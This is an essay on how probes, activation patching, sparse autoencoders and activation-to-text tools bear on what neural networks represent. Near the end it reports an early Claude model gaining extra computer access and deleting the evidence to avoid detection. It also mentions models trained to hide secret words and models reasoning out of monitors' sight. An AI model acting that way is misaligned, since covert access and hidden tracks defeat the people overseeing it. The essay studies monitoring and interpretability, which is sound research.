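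That is a good objection to equating correctness with success, but it does not show that we can do without misrepresentation. A map that is right only about the motorways is still wrong about the other roads. Without an account of what would make a state incorrect, we cannot use Yetman's conditions to decide whether a detector that responds to horses, and to cows in the dark, ever makes a mistake. His answer to Levinstein and Herrmann has a similar gap, because a state may carry information about both truth and a correlate of truth, and he does not try to explain what determines content.

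*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adapts the criteria to belief. Its accuracy requirement corresponds to Harding's information criterion, since beliefs should carry information about the world by being true. It also requires that the model use the representation. In practice, this is harder to test for truth than for grammar, because we know what a model should do differently if it represents a singular noun as plural, but truth could affect almost anything it writes.

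### Information, usability and use

Some disagreements about what probes show arise because people mean different things by "representation". Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy use the word.

| Level | What makes a state a representation | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It depends statistically on some condition | A correlation |
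| 2. Usability | Its information is relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use | A successful simple probe |
| 3. Use | It affects what the system does | A change in behaviour after an intervention |

For example, a rat's brain may carry information about the texture of a maze's walls. At the first level, this is enough for the brain to represent texture. At the second, it also matters whether other parts of the brain could easily read the information and whether texture helps the rat with its task, as it might if the rat could climb out. At the third, the brain state that carries the information has to influence where the rat goes.

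Baker and colleagues think each of these levels suits a different kind of research, and they do not rank them. They think an engineer comparing the layers of a network, for example, may need only the first. Researchers go wrong when they gather evidence at one level and draw a conclusion at another. A linear probe gives evidence at the second level, so a researcher who uses one to conclude that a network relies on a property has gone beyond the evidence.

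The plain filter account belongs to the first level, where the disjunction problem arises. Baker and colleagues illustrate the problem with people who see faces in electrical sockets. At the second level, a face-detecting brain area's response to a socket counts as an error if we assume the area's task is to find other people.

The choice of probe could also introduce a kind of error. Activations for faces and sockets might differ in a way that only a complicated decoder could detect. If we assume that the brain reads them linearly, the linear reader's mistakes count as misrepresentations. But that relies on an assumption about the reader, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that we can't use the second level to settle disputes about which readers or tasks to assume.

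### From concepts to propositions

A probe can correctly identify something a model represents without showing what the model represents about it. Chalmers distinguishes concepts, such as "kill" and "humans", from propositions, which can be true or false. A probe might show that both concepts are active, but they would be active whether the model was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

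Some probes do target propositions, such as "There is a black tile on e4." In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues used short texts about a miniature world to train similar probes to detect from a model's activations whether a key was in a chest. But each probe covers only the proposition it was trained for, so a list of such probes would miss any thought that nobody had anticipated.

Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress on this in 2024 by building propositions out of parts. One probe identifies the names in a text and another identifies the countries. A third matches each name to its country by comparing a particular part of the activations, where the model gives connected items matching values. If a text mentions Greg, another person, Italy and France, the method can recover that Greg lives in Italy. It can recover combinations of names and countries that no one listed beforehand, but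 only for the types of concept and relation that the researchers chose.

We would also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition. A model could represent that a war has started because it believes this, because it is supposing it, or because starting a war is its goal. Chalmers notes that probes apply most naturally to states like belief, since researchers can label the training examples by checking what is true in a game or a miniature world. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need examples labelled with the model's goals, which are what the probe is meant to detect.

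## What interventions and learned features add

Changing a network's activations can show that the network uses the information a probe finds in them. A probe alone cannot show this because it leaves the network unchanged, which is why Harding's second criterion for representation requires changing the activations.

### Activation patching

The standard way to change a model's activations is activation patching, which means copying them from one run of the model into another. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and we want to know whether a certain layer represents Texas as an intermediate step.

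1. Run the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and save that layer's activations.
2. Run the model on the Dallas sentence, but overwrite that layer's activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the later layers finish the calculation, and see whether the answer has changed to "Sacramento".

If patching a layer's activations changes the model's answer, the layer carries something that helps determine that answer. Researchers then patch smaller pieces, such as the activations for a single word, to find out which ones affect the answer.

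Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a related experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 in which researchers at Anthropic suppressed an internal feature associated with Texas and put one associated with California in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best available standard for an explanation, because a wrong explanation would have failed the test. They caution that the features came from a substitute model, trained to imitate Claude using more readable parts, while the answer came from Claude.

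A switch to "Sacramento" does not quite show that the patched internal state represents California. By a late layer the model may already have worked out the answer, and the patch would then have copied "Sacramento". It would help to patch the same internal state into a question about a U.S. state's largest city, where a representation of California should produce "Los Angeles". Similarly, if we test the dog unit by copying activations from a photograph of a poodle into a run on a photograph of a bicycle, we copy information about fur along with information about the dog. To separate the two, we would also have to copy activations from a photograph of a fur rug. As with a probe, someone has to choose inputs in which the candidate properties occur separately.

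Scoring also takes some judgement. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) counts a patch as successful if the model then prefers the answer that fits the copied activations. It excludes prompts that the model got wrong before patching, which left 90–98% of the pairs in tests on names and pronouns but only 57–77% in a test on comparing numbers. A failed patch is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

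### The Othello network's internal board

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on the move lists of about 20 million computer-generated games. A legal move in Othello traps at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and every trapped disc changes colour. The move lists don't record these changes, but only about one in 10,000 of the trained model's top-ranked moves was illegal.

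Li and colleagues' non-linear probes misclassified fewer than 2% of squares in the best layers, compared with about a quarter when the same kind of probe was used on an untrained copy of the network. This comparison matters because, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* points out, we learn little about a network from finding a world model in its activations if an equally simple function could find one in the input. For example, counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of gender and geography.

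Li and colleagues then chose a square partway through a game and adjusted the model's activations until the probe reported a disc of the other colour there. They repeated the edit at later layers, which might otherwise have restored the original colour from information elsewhere in the network. Changing a disc's colour can change which moves are legal. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, and it is black's turn. Black may play on the empty square because that would trap the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would no longer be legal. Li and colleagues compared the model's preferred moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

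On average, the model's moves differed from the altered board's legal moves by about 2.7 per position without the edit and about 0.1 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach. The model could not have memorised suitable moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it calculates its moves from something like a board.

Nanda and colleagues' linear probe for "mine", "yours" or empty made a much simpler edit possible. They added a fixed list of numbers to the activations:

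h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original state, d is the direction the probe associates with "mine" rather than "yours", and α sets the size of the change. These edits worked about as well as the earlier ones.

The first edits succeeded even though "black or white" was the wrong description, because on any single turn it calls for the same change as "mine or yours". When black is to move, turning a white disc black also turns "yours" into "mine". A non-linear probe can compute whose turn it is and convert between the two descriptions, so edits guided by that probe work under either one. To tell the descriptions apart, we have to add the same direction on both players' turns.

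| What the direction codes | Effect on a disc when black is to move | Effect on a disc when white is to move |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" | Becomes black | Becomes black |
| "Mine" | Becomes black | Becomes white |

The directions Nanda and colleagues found matched the second row. The researchers had chosen "black" and "white" as labels for their probes, and the first round of edits could not have corrected those labels.

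The description "mine or yours" may also need correcting. Researchers scored the edits by legal moves, and Vafa and colleagues found that Othello models learn new tasks as if only the legal moves mattered. Both results could be true of one network if it represents the board mainly to calculate legal moves. No edit could show whether the network represents an Othello board or a field of sheep and goats in a game with the same rules, which is what Cappelen and Dever's view of content would lead us to expect.

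### A patch through a dormant pathway

Adding a direction changes only one combination of activations, so it is more precise than replacing a whole layer. But Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can create an effect the network never normally produces.

Suppose a network has three units, a, b and c, and its output is 2b + c, where 1 means "dog" and 0 means "no dog". Unit a is active for dogs but has no effect on the output. Unit b would affect the output, but it is zero for every photograph, so the output depends only on c.

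| | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog photograph | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bicycle photograph after the patch | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

Suppose we patch the direction that weights a and b equally. The sum a + b is 0 for the bicycle and 1 for the dog, so the patch raises it by 1, adding half to each unit. The output changes to "dog", as it would if the network represented dogs along this direction. But the patch used a's correlation with dogs to switch on b, which ordinary photographs never switch on.

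Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2, in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Patching one direction in a middle layer cut the model's preference for the right name by nearly half. But patching every activation in that part of the layer did not reduce the preference at all, which should not happen if the direction is part of the normal route. When they removed the part of the direction that, like unit a, has no effect on later layers, most of the patch's effect disappeared. A direction elsewhere in the network, where earlier work suggested the information passes, kept most of its effect under the same check.

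Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations everyone would accept can count as illusions by this definition, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. Their reply is a reason not to treat the check as decisive, but it does not answer the objection to the three-unit patch, which is that the patch puts the network into a state no photograph produces. On the filter account, that state has no cell and therefore no content, even if it reliably makes the network answer "dog".

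### Matching an algorithm to a network

Some researchers test a whole algorithm at once, using causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. Suppose a network receives two pairs of letters and must output "yes" only if the letters match in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm could calculate P, whether the first pair matches, then Q, whether the second pair matches, and output "yes" if P and Q are both true or both false.

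For AABC, P is true and Q is false, so the algorithm's answer is "no". If we replace P with its value for ABCC, which is false, the answer becomes "yes". We then make the same swap in the network by copying the activations we think encode P from its run on ABCC into its run on AABC, and check whether its answer also becomes "yes". The score is the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

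This is much stricter than checking that the two give the same answers to ordinary inputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls the weaker standard behavioural faithfulness. Its own standard, explanatory faithfulness, requires each step of the explanation to match the network's activations at the corresponding layer.

But to say that a step in an algorithm matches some activations, we need a map from one to the other. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild conditions almost any algorithm matches almost any network. One condition is that different inputs produce different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues have since shown is nearly always true of language models. The map can then recover the entire input, compute the algorithm itself,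 and produce activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. In an experiment with sentences like the one about Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues found that language models with random weights got a perfect score for matching the algorithm, even though they could not do the task at all.

Researchers who use probes allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, and test them on new inputs. This is a sensible remedy, because with an unrestricted map we would find an algorithm whether or not it was there. But it works only if networks encode the steps of their calculations simply. If a network does not, a linear map will miss an algorithm that is there.

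### Learning a dictionary of features

In all these tests someone has to propose a property first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that produces its own list of candidates, by learning to rebuild a model's activations from a few items in a large dictionary. Each item, or feature, is a direction. For an activation h, the autoencoder calculates how strongly each feature is present and then adds the features up:

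zⱼ = max(0, wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

ĥ = c + Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here zⱼ is the strength of feature j, dⱼ is its direction, ĥ is the rebuilt activation, and training sets w, b, c and d. Training tries to make the following total small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first part penalises a poor copy. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units, so single units respond to mixtures such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. This is the main reason for wanting a dictionary. Suppose a layer has two units, and a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The state (3, 4) can be described as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The second part of the penalty is 7λ for the first description and 5λ for the other, so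 training the autoencoder favors using the third direction alone. If the first two directions stood for red and round, we might label the third "tomato". The dictionary would list this feature even though the network may calculate redness and roundness separately and never use the combination.

A dictionary feature behaves like a filter. It is zero for most inputs and does not distinguish among them, so its content is coarse even when the model's full state distinguishes every input. However, this grouping happens in the autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct the model's state accurately from few features, whether or not the model groups inputs the same way. As Šekrst and Geld note, training does not reward readable features either. A person or another model names each feature afterwards by looking for what its most activating inputs have in common, then checks whether the name predicts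 the feature's activity on new text. A name can pass this check even if it describes only a correlate of what the feature represents.

Two findings from 2025 raised doubts about whether these features belong to the model. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations, varying only the autoencoders' random starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both autoencoders. An older type of autoencoder gave more stable results. Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, and the features scored about as interpretable in automated tests as those from trained models.

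Interventions can also fail. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports attempts to change which verb GPT-2 preferred by copying the strengths of five features from another sentence. With standard features, the edit succeeded on none of 512 prompts. A variant of the method succeeded on 9% on average, with a range of 3% to 18% across different random starts. The edits did not change the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so GPT-2 may have kept relying on information there.

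Defenders have reasonable answers to some of this. Two dictionaries can share few features and both be accurate, just as a road map and a geological map of the same county can both be accurate while sharing few lines. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. If intervening on a feature changes the model's answers as predicted, that is evidence for the feature, whether or not a second dictionary contains it. Random networks still preserve information about which words are in the text, so some of their features unsurprisingly correspond to particular words. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every dictionary with one from a random network and measuring how abstract its features are. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme still called sparse autoencoders a "valuable tool" in Anthropic's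 *Circuits Updates* (2026).

These replies defend dictionaries as tools but give up the claim that we could read a model's contents directly from the list, which would have been the more interesting result for a theory of representation.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now doubts that networks need dictionaries and argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable units in its last layer, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's units were easy to interpret. On this view, most units that seem to mix unrelated things actually group related ones. Many apparent disjunctions would then be coarser determinates, provided we can say what makes their members alike. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. An interpretable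 unit can also still have the wrong label.

### Turning activations into text

Researchers can train a language model to describe activations in words, rather than name features one by one themselves. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about activations from another copy of the same model. They put placeholder symbols in the oracle's prompt, added the activations at those positions, and followed them with a question such as "Is this statement true?" The roughly one million training examples included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the words before or after the activations.

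To check the oracle's answers, Karvonen and colleagues tested it on models whose secrets were already known. Twenty of these models had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In a test with secret encoded instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often gives wrong answers without any sign of doubt.

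An oracle could answer correctly by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and interpreting it, as anyone with the text could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule out this possibility by training models on facts about 100 fictional people and then giving them prompts that contained only a name, so the facts could not come from the prompt. Oracles for openly available models named details such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

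The same problem affects studies in which models report on themselves. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a test in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well, so success did not require special access to the activations.

Natural language autoencoders need no list of right answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

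1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E stands for an average over many activations, and h̄ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and returning h̄ every time scores 0. Šekrst and Geld report scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

One objection is that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. Suppose the describing model writes "Rome" whenever the activation concerns Paris, and "Paris" whenever it concerns Rome. If the model that rebuilds activations from descriptions has learned the same swap, it will rebuild these activations correctly from false descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found private codes of this general kind in an artificial setting where the truth was known, and the reconstruction depended on the false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the describing model on ordinary summaries, then penalise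 it for drifting from that style. This keeps the descriptions fluent but doesn't ensure that they are true.

In filter terms, a good reconstruction shows that the description keeps most of the differences between activations, but its words may not name the property those differences depend on.

Interventions provide a better check. When Claude was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, they edited a description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's choices changed accordingly. They take this as evidence of what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply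 that the choices would have changed in the same way if the edited state were a representation of the instructions, or merely a disposition to give certain outputs. As with Othello, the edit confirms that the state affects the output but doesn't settle how to describe that state.

Longer training does not reliably improve the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The descriptions soon became better at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model might be using on a maths problem. After about 100 of the 500 rounds of training, they became worse at both, although reconstruction kept improving. A reward for true claims made the descriptions more accurate when added briefly at the end of training,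 but made them vague when applied throughout.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant test of the gap between information and use. In one of their examples, a model misstated the range of a short function's output in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such edits, only some of which changed a model's behaviour, and asked an AI agent to predict which ones did. The agent predicted no better with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the conversation alone. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions linked the two as cause and effect only 0.6% of the time.

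The agent could not intervene on the model, because that would have amounted to running the experiment. The result is therefore evidence against reading activations to find causes, but not against patching.

### What Anthropic now expects from these tools

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it no longer puts most of its effort into a complete account of how models work. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

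Part of the reason is that breaking a network down into understandable parts has proved difficult, while turning activations into text has gone better. The need for text-based tools has also grown. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools on models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

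Monitoring is a less demanding use than explanation. Bazzani and Mossing mention an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to gain extra access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. A monitor that flagged the episode would have been useful even if the underlying state tracked something slightly different, such as deleting files after breaking a rule, because either would be a good reason for someone to look. An investigator who wants to explain why the model did it has to know which of the two the state tracked, and would need to find or construct cases where one occurs without the other.
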